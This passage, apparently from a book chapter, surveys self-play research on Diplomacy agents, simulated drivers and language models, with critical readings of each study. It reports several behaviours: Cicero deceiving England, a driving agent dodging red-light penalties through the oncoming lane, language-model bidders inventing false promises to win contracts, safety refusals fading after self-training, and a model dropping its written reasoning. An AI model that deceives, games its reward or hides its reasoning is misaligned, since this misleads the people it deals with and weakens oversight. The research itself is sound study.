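DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players it scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck, and it won all 13 games as Austria. This was superhuman play, but an agent trained solely to beat a fixed copy of DORA won about 90 percent of its games against it.

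The results were different in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues tested each kind of agent by placing one copy of it among six copies of another kind. If all the players were equally strong, each would average a score of 14.3 percent.

| One agent | Among six imitators (DipNet) | Among six imitators with search (SearchBot) | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
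| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Learner that started from human play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

SearchBot, which learned from human games and looks one turn ahead, did very badly against copies of DORA. But DORA also did slightly worse than average against copies of SearchBot. If DORA were simply the better player, it should have done well in both settings.

The same problem appeared between two DORAs trained the same way from different random starts, so human data can't have been the cause. Each had become very good at playing with copies of itself, but one copy of the first scored only 7.5 percent among six of the second, and one copy of the second scored only 3.2 percent among six of the first.

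### Conventions that only work at home

Suppose two allies want to take a province that either of their armies could enter. One army has to attack and the other has to support it. The allies take the province if they both expect the same army to attack, whichever one it is, and fail if they expect different ones.

Let x be the share of players who expect the western army to attack, and let a match pay 1 and a mismatch 0. The western convention then earns x on average and the eastern one 1 − x. Putting these payoffs into the replicator equation, which earlier produced endless cycles in rock-paper-scissors, gives

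rate of change of x = x · (1 − x) · (2x − 1)

This is positive when x is above one half and negative when x is below it. A population that starts at 55 percent western therefore becomes entirely western, and one that starts at 45 percent becomes entirely eastern. Both outcomes are equilibria, since nobody gains by switching alone, and chance early in training can decide between them. A player from the eastern population who joins the western one gets nothing from its alliances, even though it plays perfectly by the standards it learned.

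Two-player zero-sum games like Go do not have this difficulty. Even when there are several equilibria, a player can use a strategy from one against an opponent using another and lose nothing by the mismatch. In seven-player Diplomacy, and in any game that depends on cooperation, an agent has to know which of many equilibria the others are playing, as well as play skilfully. Through self-play it can learn only the one its copies use.

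Starting from human play helps an agent find the human arrangement, but the agent may move away from it as training continues. The learner in the last row of the table started from human play and scored 36.3 percent among SearchBots. To get that result, Bakhtin and colleagues had to stop training early and freeze the network that proposed moves, so that it kept proposing human-like ones. In later tests against a mixed group of Diplomacy programs, a version with the frozen network scored 20 percent, while one whose network kept updating scored 15 percent.

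### The human-data anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took a more systematic approach: let the agent improve on human play, but charge it for every departure. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would take action a, as estimated by an imitating network. Let u(a) be the action's expected payoff and π(a) the probability that the agent takes it. The agent chooses π to maximise

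Σ π(a) · u(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)]

The first sum is the agent's expected payoff. The second is the KL divergence of its play from human play, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence.

The best π follows from asking what happens when the agent shifts a little probability towards action a. The objective changes at the rate

u(a) − λ · log[π(a) / τ(a)] − λ

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. The last λ is the same for all of them, so u(a) − λ · log[π(a) / τ(a)] must also be constant. Rearranging gives

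π(a) = τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the payoff.

Suppose an agent has made a promise that people in its position keep 90 percent of the time. Keeping it is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 2. With λ at 1, the weights are 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 for keeping and 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for breaking, so the agent keeps its promise about 77 percent of the time. With λ at 0.25, the weights are 0.9 × e⁴ = 49 and 0.1 × e⁸ = 298, so it keeps its promise only 14 percent of the time. The two choices are equally likely when λ is about 0.46.

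Raising the reward for breaking the promise has the same effect as loosening the anchor. If λ stays at 1 but the reward rises from 2 to 5, promise-keeping again falls to 14 percent. An anchor that seemed strong enough in low-stakes tests could therefore fail when the stakes are higher, even if the agent hasn't changed.

The formula preserves human conventions much better. If two actions have the same payoff, their factors are equal, and the agent copies the human proportions however small λ is. If the other players already follow the human convention, conforming also has a higher payoff, so the anchor and the payoff both favor it. The formula preserves human vices in the same way. Where breaking a promise has the same payoff as keeping it, this agent still breaks one promise in ten, the human rate.

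### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the anchor to human play into self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mix of those with a high λ, who stay close to ordinary human play, and those with a low λ, who pursue the best result. It therefore estimates the value of a position as if reasonably strong, reasonably human-like players will continue from there.

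Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, DORA and a fourth agent played in a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The 62 human players knew that every game included an AI but not which player it was. Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27 percent and ranked first by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26 percent and ranked third. DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd. It had easily beaten human-trained programs when its copies filled the other seats, but it scored about average among people.

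The margins of error were about four percentage points, too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Three expert players judged the games without knowing who was who. All three picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent, and all three picked a Diplodocus version as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

The anchor did not necessarily give Diplodocus human goals. After the opening turn, Diplodocus chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001, on a scale where winning the whole game is worth 1, so an order that raised its expected score by one percentage point outweighed almost any human preference for a different one. The human data still shaped which orders it considered, but most of the anchoring applied to its model of the other players. An accurate model of people is as useful for exploiting them as for cooperating with them.

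### Whether Cicero deceived

Players can't exchange messages in no-press Diplomacy, so they can't lie in words. Cicero, which Meta presented later in 2022, played the full game and negotiated in English. In an anonymous online league, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. A planning system anchored to human play chose its moves, and a language model trained on messages from human games wrote to the other players. Meta tied the messages to the moves Cicero was planning at the time, and described the agent as largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke to.

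Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this description in a 2023 survey of AI deception. In one game they cite, Cicero was playing France and arranged with Germany for a German move into the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone attacked there.

The strongest defence of Cicero is that it replans every turn, so it can make a promise sincerely and drop it when the position changes. That would explain many of its broken promises, but it doesn't fit the North Sea case well, because Cicero made the arrangement with Germany before it gave England the assurance. If deception means a statement that misleads another player to the sender's advantage, the assurance was deceptive, whatever was happening inside the system.

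The source of the behaviour is harder to establish, because a transcript can't separate two influences. Human players lie in Diplomacy, so the language model had plenty of examples to imitate, and the planner favoured moves that succeeded when the victim suspected nothing.

### Driving without human drivers

Driving looks like another case where agents trained by self-play should do badly among people. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes have come in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving is probably not zero-sum. When two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, one has to give way, and both lose if they crash.

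Yet Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, produced humanlike driving with no human driving data. Their simulator at Apple, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each a destination. A single network controls all of them, from lorries to pedestrians. Over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, it learned three-point turns, ways out of gridlock and zipper merging, in which cars from two lanes take turns.

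The same network beat specialised systems on three standard driving tests. It scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, higher than several methods trained on recordings of people. In a simulation where every road user put safety first, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

That last figure comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the network, and DORA also excelled among copies of itself. The three driving tests are better evidence because the network had never encountered the other vehicles. Still, those vehicles mostly ran on simple rules, even when they followed routes that human drivers had recorded, so the tests provide little evidence of how real drivers would respond to the network's actions.

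Although the training used no human data, people also designed the reward. Agents earned reward for reaching their goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the centre of their lane and facing along it, and they were penalised for running red lights and stop signs. Each agent had its own random weights for these terms, which the network received as an input. When the researchers turned down an agent's weight for red lights, the same network became more likely to run them. The network's tendency to stop at red lights therefore depended on a setting that people had provided, and self-play taught it how to drive under each setting.

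Playing against copies may not have been the deciding factor. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training one simulated car with training up to eleven that shared a network, and found no consistent advantage for self-play, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers by self-play for 100 billion steps and then put them among cars that followed a simple standard formula. Even that much training did not teach them to handle the unfamiliar traffic. The study attributes Gigaflow's ability to handle such traffic to its random reward weights, which put cautious, reckless and law-breaking drivers on the training roads.

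### Which rules the road imposes

The most informative test of human norms is in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). The researchers trained drivers in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. They left out some of the rewards for obeying traffic rules, then checked by hand which rules the drivers followed anyway. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored far lower on the standard tests.

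The cars did learn to turn from the correct lane. In 127 of 128 situations where a car began in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning.

The cars learned to sort out who goes first at a junction without using the rule that people use. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a line telling it to give way. There were no collisions, so one car always let the other go, but in 59 percent of cases the car on the main road yielded. Hiding the line changed the outcome in one of the 63 encounters.

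Pedestrians fared worse. The driver stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk 39 percent of the time. If the person was already crossing, it usually passed behind them, but 15 percent of the time it cut in front.

The driver sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by swinging into the oncoming lane. This worked because the simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalized only cars that crossed the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed 16 percent of them to this trick. Most of the others occurred because the training simulator and the test defined running a red light differently.

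One way to tell which norms a task imposes is to imagine a population that follows the opposite rule. Drivers who ignored oncoming cars would crash under any traffic code, so we can rely on self-play to teach them to avoid collisions. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does it. The choice is arbitrary, so self-play could settle on either side unless the map or reward specified one. Giving way to traffic on the main road is similar, since the rule works mainly because both drivers expect the same thing.

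Stopping for a waiting pedestrian is neither arbitrary nor required by the task. The opposite rule is plainly worse for pedestrians, but drivers lose a few seconds by stopping and got no reward for it in Tartu, so a population of drivers that never stopped would still score well.

Which honest signal means "food here" is arbitrary, as the two light codes of the signalling robots showed, but whether to send that signal truthfully is not. The robots signalled truthfully only when selection favored it.

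### A pinch of human data

Several groups have used human data to keep self-play drivers closer to human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the concern that drivers trained only for reward may behave unpredictably around people. As its agents train together, it uses a large model of human driving to give them a signal for how human-like their behaviour is. An earlier method, Human-Regularized PPO, penalised departures from a small set of human demonstrations.

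In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) cut that set to 30 minutes of driving, about 2,500 times less than comparable methods use. The rest of the reward depended only on whether agents reached their goals safely. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting agents coordinated well with human drivers.

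Half an hour of recorded driving can be enough here if self-play teaches the driving skills and the recordings only have to show which conventions people use. It is far too little to teach anyone to drive on its own. Choosing between two equally good conventions takes very little information, and by the anchor formula the agent loses nothing by it.

*TerraZero* (2026) trains driving agents without human demonstrations, arguing that imitation penalties tie agents to what the recorded drivers happened to do, when self-play could explore further. *SHRED* (2026) also does without demonstrations, and instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards and ways of moving. The objection to imitation has some force for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, as AlphaGo Zero's record against a counterpart trained to imitate human players suggests. It is weaker where the car has to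 guess what a person expects of it.

Sisask and colleagues suggest addressing the crosswalk failure with a penalty for driving past someone who is waiting. For priority at junctions, they could not find a general way to compute whether a car had yielded, so they suggest learning it from human drivers.

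## Language models that train against copies of themselves

Some self-play drivers needed only half an hour of human recordings, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human text before they practise with copies of themselves. These copies set them problems, play games against them or criticise their answers.

Developers want models to train against copies of themselves because problems written by people are expensive, and because people may run out of useful problems to give a model that surpasses them. This training mostly rewards right answers and wins, and seldom rewards the other habits the model learned by imitating people. Testing the model before and after can show which of those habits last.

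### How Absolute Zero works

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write and solve their own programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a short Python program, an input and its output, with one part missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from a description and some examples.

A single model plays both the proposer, which writes puzzles, and the solver. A typical round runs as follows.

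1. The proposer sees some earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input that differ from them. The first example it ever sees is a program that returns its input unchanged.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a banned software package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, Python's output completes the puzzle.
3. The solver tries the puzzle several times, and Python checks each answer.
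4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using the results from both roles.

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed,

proposer's reward = 1 − s when s is between 0 and 1, and 0 when s is exactly 0 or 1

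The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver solves once in eight tries, and 0.125 for one it solves seven times in eight. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for puzzles the solver can only just manage. Impossible puzzles earn no reward. Neither do trivial ones, so the proposer and solver can't settle into the collusion that Sklar, Blair and Pollack warned about in 1998.

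The checker is also hard to fool. A solver that has to write a program sees only half of the examples, so it can't pass by listing the answers.

The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6 percent. The Qwen model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although the method trained it only on programs.

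Coevolution between the two roles explains little of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues started from a general Qwen model, training both roles raised the average by 7 points, and training only the solver raised it by 5.6.

### What "zero data" means

"Zero data" refers only to the puzzles. The models had already learned Python, English and arithmetic from human text, and people chose the kinds of puzzle, the checks and the reward.

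The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained about 6, 10 and 13 points. Llama 3.1, a weaker model with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 in an earlier project that used human-written problems.

The Llama model also produced some reasoning that alarmed the researchers, in one case writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

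This is weak evidence that the model had acquired a hostile aim. The proposer gets the most reward for puzzles the solver usually fails, so its talk of outsmarting machines may just describe its task. The reward has nothing to do with "less intelligent humans", a phrase that may echo human writing about AI. A better test would compare how often the model writes such things before and after training, and check whether it acts on them in other tasks.

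### Where the reward comes from

Python can check a program but not an essay, so other methods need a different evaluator. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the rules of games as the evaluator. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Playing these games improved reasoning on unrelated tests. The average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent across eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. When the same model was trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, it reached 39.7 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits such as working through cases one by one carried over from the games.

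The games may also have taught the model less welcome skills, such as deception. After training, it won 84 percent of its games of Truth and Deception against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 50 percent, though it had never practised that game. The wins don't show whether it got better at deceiving or at spotting deception, or whether it would mislead anyone outside a game.

An earlier method used a reward model, a network that scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences. In *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a creator wrote new variants of the prompts on which a solver's best and worst answers received very different scores. Training on these variants raised a Gemma model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 51.6 to 60.1 percent.

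In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single Qwen model with 3 billion parameters plays proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores the questions and the answers, but its reward depends only on whether it writes its score in the right format. It gets full reward for a wrong score in the right format, so its accuracy depends on what the model learned before and on whatever it picks up from training in the other two roles.

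The proposer's reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for the question's quality, difficulty and format. Suppose a muddled question scores 0.2 for quality, 1 for difficulty because the solver always fails it, and 1 for format. Its reward is (0.2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.73, the same as for a clear question that scores 0.9 for quality, 0.3 for difficulty and 1 for format. The reward alone would therefore not stop the proposer from writing muddled questions.

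Chen and colleagues added a filter that excludes questions with a quality score below 0.7 from the solver's training pool. Their best version raised the model's average score from 55.3 to 59.9 percent, but without the filter the score reached only 56.2 percent.

In *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents earn rewards by arguing over solutions to problems. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes, and a third scores the solution from 1 to 3 in light of the criticism. A score of 3 earns the solver a reward of 1 and the critic 0, a score of 1 does the reverse, and a score of 2 earns each of them a half. The scoring agent gains nothing whichever score it gives, and loses a point only if its output is in the wrong format.

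Xue and colleagues took their 2,000 training problems from existing collections and used a KL penalty to keep each agent close to its initial model. The trained agents outperformed untrained ones by up to 19.8 percentage points in one set-up, but by at most 2.2 when an agent worked alone in the ordinary way.

### Why most old skills survive

The experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues on forgetting help explain how a model can practise so much without losing its earlier abilities. Suppose the starting model gives the two correct answers to a question probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and gives wrong answers the remaining 0.6. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the correct ones, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Each has grown by a factor of 2.5, so the KL divergence from the starting model is log 2.5, or about 0.9.

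If the model instead imitates a teacher who always gives the second answer, that answer's probability grows tenfold and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but imitation moves it much further from its original distribution.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully successful behaviour closest to the starting model. They also compared four training methods on science questions. The two that learned from the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

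Imitation can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if someone chooses the examples well. This happened in the toy task with handwritten digits when the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the network least and trained it to imitate those.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will preserve a habit that lowers the reward, and none of the benchmarks for forgetting tested whether a model refuses harmful requests.

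### When a model stops writing out its reasoning

SPIRAL shows how a useful human habit can disappear. In some games, one seat has an advantage. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a first player who wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest averages 0.4. Training on raw results would tend to reinforce whatever the first player did, good or bad. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted each seat's running average from its results, so in this example a first-player win would count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4.

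Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per response to almost none, and its score on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 44 to 40 percent. With it, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose to 47 percent.

The model had learned from text to write out its reasoning, but the games rewarded only the result. The habit seems to have survived only when the training signal reflected its contribution to winning. People also read this reasoning to check what a model is doing, so they could lose a means of oversight if a model learned to win without writing it out.

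### Safety before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the trained Absolute Zero models on harmful requests. Every trained model gave safe responses less often than its starting model. The researchers then repeated the training for 200 steps on two Qwen models and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually.

The self-written puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. One possible reason the models became less cautious is that the training always rewarded an answer and never a refusal. Absolute Zero starts from models that have not had the usual chatbot training, so the caution they lost presumably came from pretraining on human text.

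Adding safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below its original level.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets itself new tasks based on its recent failures. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it did neither.

These results fit the finding that old skills mostly survive. A model can keep its knowledge of science and still become more compliant, and a small shift in probabilities may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer. But Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version, not with one trained for as long on human-written problems, so the decline may come from narrow training in general rather than from models setting their own tasks.

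Behaviour can change just as much while the weights stay frozen. A Qwen coding agent initially refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. It then worked on a set of software tasks and wrote down strategies for later use. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent, or 66.9 percent when told to treat the notes as references rather than rules. Deleting the notes should restore the original refusal rate.

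### Negotiators that stopped using English

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained negotiating bots on English conversations in which people divided up books, hats and balls. The bots then trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the deal they reached. When both bots kept learning, their messages drifted away from English.

English is a convention, so two bots that change together can replace it with another convention as long as they still understand each other. The researchers prevented this by freezing one bot in its human-trained state, so the other had to keep using language that the frozen bot could understand.

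More recently, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model without a KL penalty to hold it to human language. The model negotiated with a frozen copy of itself, which they kept replacing with the latest version. After about 110 hours of training, its scores for following instructions, mathematics and science were close to those of the original model. The reward depended on a separate language model being able to interpret each negotiation and its outcome, which probably helped keep the conversation in ordinary language.

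### Self-play for safety

Self-play can also strengthen the caution that Shao and colleagues saw decline. Chen and colleagues cite the example of Self-RedTeam, in which a single model is trained as both attacker and defender. It writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful response and then answers them, and a reward model determines which side won.

The method worked on five models from the Llama and Qwen families. Its best result across 14 benchmarks was a 95 percent improvement in safety for models already trained on human preferences. The attacks were about 18 percent more varied by a standard measure of sentence similarity.

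Its designers proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible attack. A safe reply, such as a refusal, is always available, so a defender that can still lose has not found its best strategy. But training may never reach an equilibrium and may instead keep cycling, as the predators and prey did. The guarantee also relies on the reward model's safety scores, so an unsafe response that is scored as safe would count as a successful defence. Because the attacker and defender share weights, the training that makes the model safer also gives it practice in writing attacks.

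### Self-play for compromise

Anantaprayoon and colleagues wanted to teach their negotiator to reconcile conflicting values. They used 1,100 dilemmas written by Gemini 3 Pro, such as whether a therapist should report a client's confession when an innocent person is in prison for the crime. The model and its copy took opposing positions and had up to seven turns to agree on a plan. GPT-4o mini decided whether they had agreed, then scored the final plan from 0 to 5. Failure to agree received a 0.

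During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 percent. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, judged how the trained and original models resolved new conflicts. It preferred the trained model's resolutions in 57 to 63 percent of the comparisons in which it gave a consistent verdict.

A third model trained for the same values by answering questions on its own instead of negotiating. It resolved conflicts less well than the original model, and the negotiator beat it in 68 to 73 percent of comparisons. On open-ended questions, the negotiator won only about 40 percent of comparisons on how well the answers expressed the intended values. Practice in negotiating therefore improved the model's negotiating more than its values in general.

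The reward also puts heavy pressure on the model to agree. Training scores eight negotiations over the same dilemma and measures how far each score is from the group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose seven reach agreement and score 4, while one fails and scores 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so each agreement gets an advantage of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. A model that held out for a good reason would receive the same penalty as one that was just stubborn. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

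The model also trained for an unusual goal, which the researchers call Collective Agency. It combines knowledge, benevolence, vitality and power, where power means the capacity to carry out one's intentions. Power is useful in almost any contest, which is why Ngo worried that agents would come to seek it for its own sake. A single score covers all four qualities, so a higher score does not show whether the model became more benevolent or more interested in power.

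## Language-model agents competing for contracts, customers and votes

A customer choosing between two sales pitches often can't check which one is true. A language-model agent competing for customers can therefore earn as much from a false promise as from a true one.

*Evolving Deception* tests this with a simulated contest for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a job, each with a private profile of its true costs, skills and timetable. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders say and picks a winner. A separate GPT-4o auditor also sees the profiles and counts the false claims.

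In one scenario, the owner of a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but need 21 days, and a senior developer would need 10 days but charge $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions. The client is instructed to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements and sounded reliable, but is given no way to check.

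After a session of five rounds, an agent reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions. Its weights stay the same. These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Turns with deception, before | Turns with deception, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
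| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Wins and deception rose together in all six models, but it is less clear that the deception caused the wins. After revision, Grok deceived in the smallest share of turns but still won more often than Gemini, Kimi or DeepSeek. Before any revision, explicitly permitting the agents to deceive made them deceive more but hardly changed how often they won.

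The "before" figures are also a doubtful baseline. They exactly match the results of a separate test in which each bidder sent a single message. In that test, the two bidders' win rates add up to only about 8 percent on average, although the client was supposed to name a winner. If the revised agents had five rounds to make their case, some of their improvement may come from the extra rounds. The deception figures are inconsistent too. With one message per session, the share of turns containing deception should equal the share of sessions containing it, but for GPT-5 these are 64 and 94 percent.

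### Honest advice and new scenarios

The researchers also tried steering the revision, using three models and ten scenarios. They advised some agents to deceive whenever it helped, and told others to win by being the best option and not to lie.

The agents given the honest advice could win, and Gemini won every contract, but they still deceived in about 40 percent of turns. Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents given no advice. The paper interprets the higher count as a sign that honesty demands more rhetorical effort, but it defines the measure as a count of false claims. The agents' original instructions also still permitted deception, which contradicted the advice.

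The researchers next tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine others. Unrevised agents won 11 to 22 percent of the new contracts. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after the advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67 percent after the advice to be honest. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better. This is plausible because a bidder can promise to meet every requirement of any job, whereas an honest bidder has to find a real advantage each time. But the gap for Qwen is three scenarios out of nine, and the "honest" strategies may have included many lies.

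Much of the deception looks deliberate, judging by what the agents wrote. Without advice, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its reflections in 80 percent of turns, and the three models recognised all their own deceptive statements when asked. After the advice to deceive, Gemini failed to acknowledge a third of its deceptive statements. Kimi described its misleading statements as "bluffing", a normal part of bargaining.

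### What an evolutionarily stable strategy is

*Evolving Deception* describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is a much stronger claim than that agents deceive. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the term in 1973 for a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can displace. Let E(S, M) be the average payoff to an agent that uses strategy S against one that uses M. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, either

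E(S, S) > E(M, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M)

A rare newcomer meets S almost every time, so whether it spreads or dies out usually depends on how well it does against S. If it does as well against S as S does against itself, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings between newcomers.

Suppose two agents bid for a contract worth 10 and the client believes whatever they say. A liar always beats an honest bidder, and two liars or two honest bidders have equal chances. A liar who wins can expect a penalty of c. Liars then average (10 − c)/2 against each other, while an honest bidder among liars gets nothing, so lying is stable when c is below 10. Honest bidders average 5 against each other, and a lone liar among them gets 10 − c, so honesty is stable when c is above 5.

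If the penalty is between 5 and 10, both strategies are stable and the population keeps whichever it started with. A penalty of 7, for example, would stop lying from spreading among honest bidders but would not make a population of liars honest.

The bidding experiment can't show that deception is stable in this sense. It had one round of revision, no agent left copies of itself, and nobody introduced honest bidders into a deceptive population to see whether they spread. Deception also didn't emerge during the experiment, since between 84 and 94 percent of sessions already contained a falsehood before the agents revised anything.

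To show that deception is stable, researchers would need to fill a population with deceptive bidders, add a few honest ones, copy the winners over many generations and find that the honest bidders always die out. They would need to test many kinds of honest bidder, including some that are good at exposing a rival's lies. The clients should also be able to adapt. The GPT-4o client never learned to doubt a bidder's promise, whereas competing robots evolved to respond less to one another's lights when those lights stopped being reliable signals near food.

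*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Its language-model agents write programs that play on their behalf, and each agent can read its opponent's code. Some agents were told to cooperate, some to deceive, and some to maximise their payoff. When the researchers made each type more or less common depending on its success, the payoff-maximisers came to dominate a coin-collecting game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, cooperative and deceptive agents both gave stable states. Deception is probably harder in these games than in a bidding contest, because the opponent can inspect the code.

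### Training on an audience's choices

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) changed the weights of two small models, Qwen and Llama, rather than their instructions, by training them to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news stories, and were told to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two drafts, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them.

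One method trained the model to imitate the draft that most of the audience preferred. It used the same formula as pretraining, but the text to imitate was the model's own successful output. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience said about the drafts. The table shows results for the second method, with GPT-4o checking the texts. A win rate of 50 percent would mean an even match with the untrained model.

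| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
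| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased in both models.

The clearest change is in Qwen's posts, where the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The change in Llama's sales pitches is much less certain because it amounts to three or four more misleading pitches out of 1,024, while GPT-4o's count for the untrained model varied between 18 and 26 across repeated checks.

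The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3 percent increase in sales and a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 percent increased misrepresentation by 5.7 percent.

The results don't show that the models had to mislead to win. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while inventing fewer figures. The outcome also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies, populist language rose more, but invented figures in speeches did not rise on average. They had no comparison model trained on drafts picked without the audience, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the audience's preferences, may have caused some of the changes.

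Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. So the training taught the model something that persuades both people and GPT-4o mini, which could just as easily be livelier writing as false detail.

### A year of running vending machines

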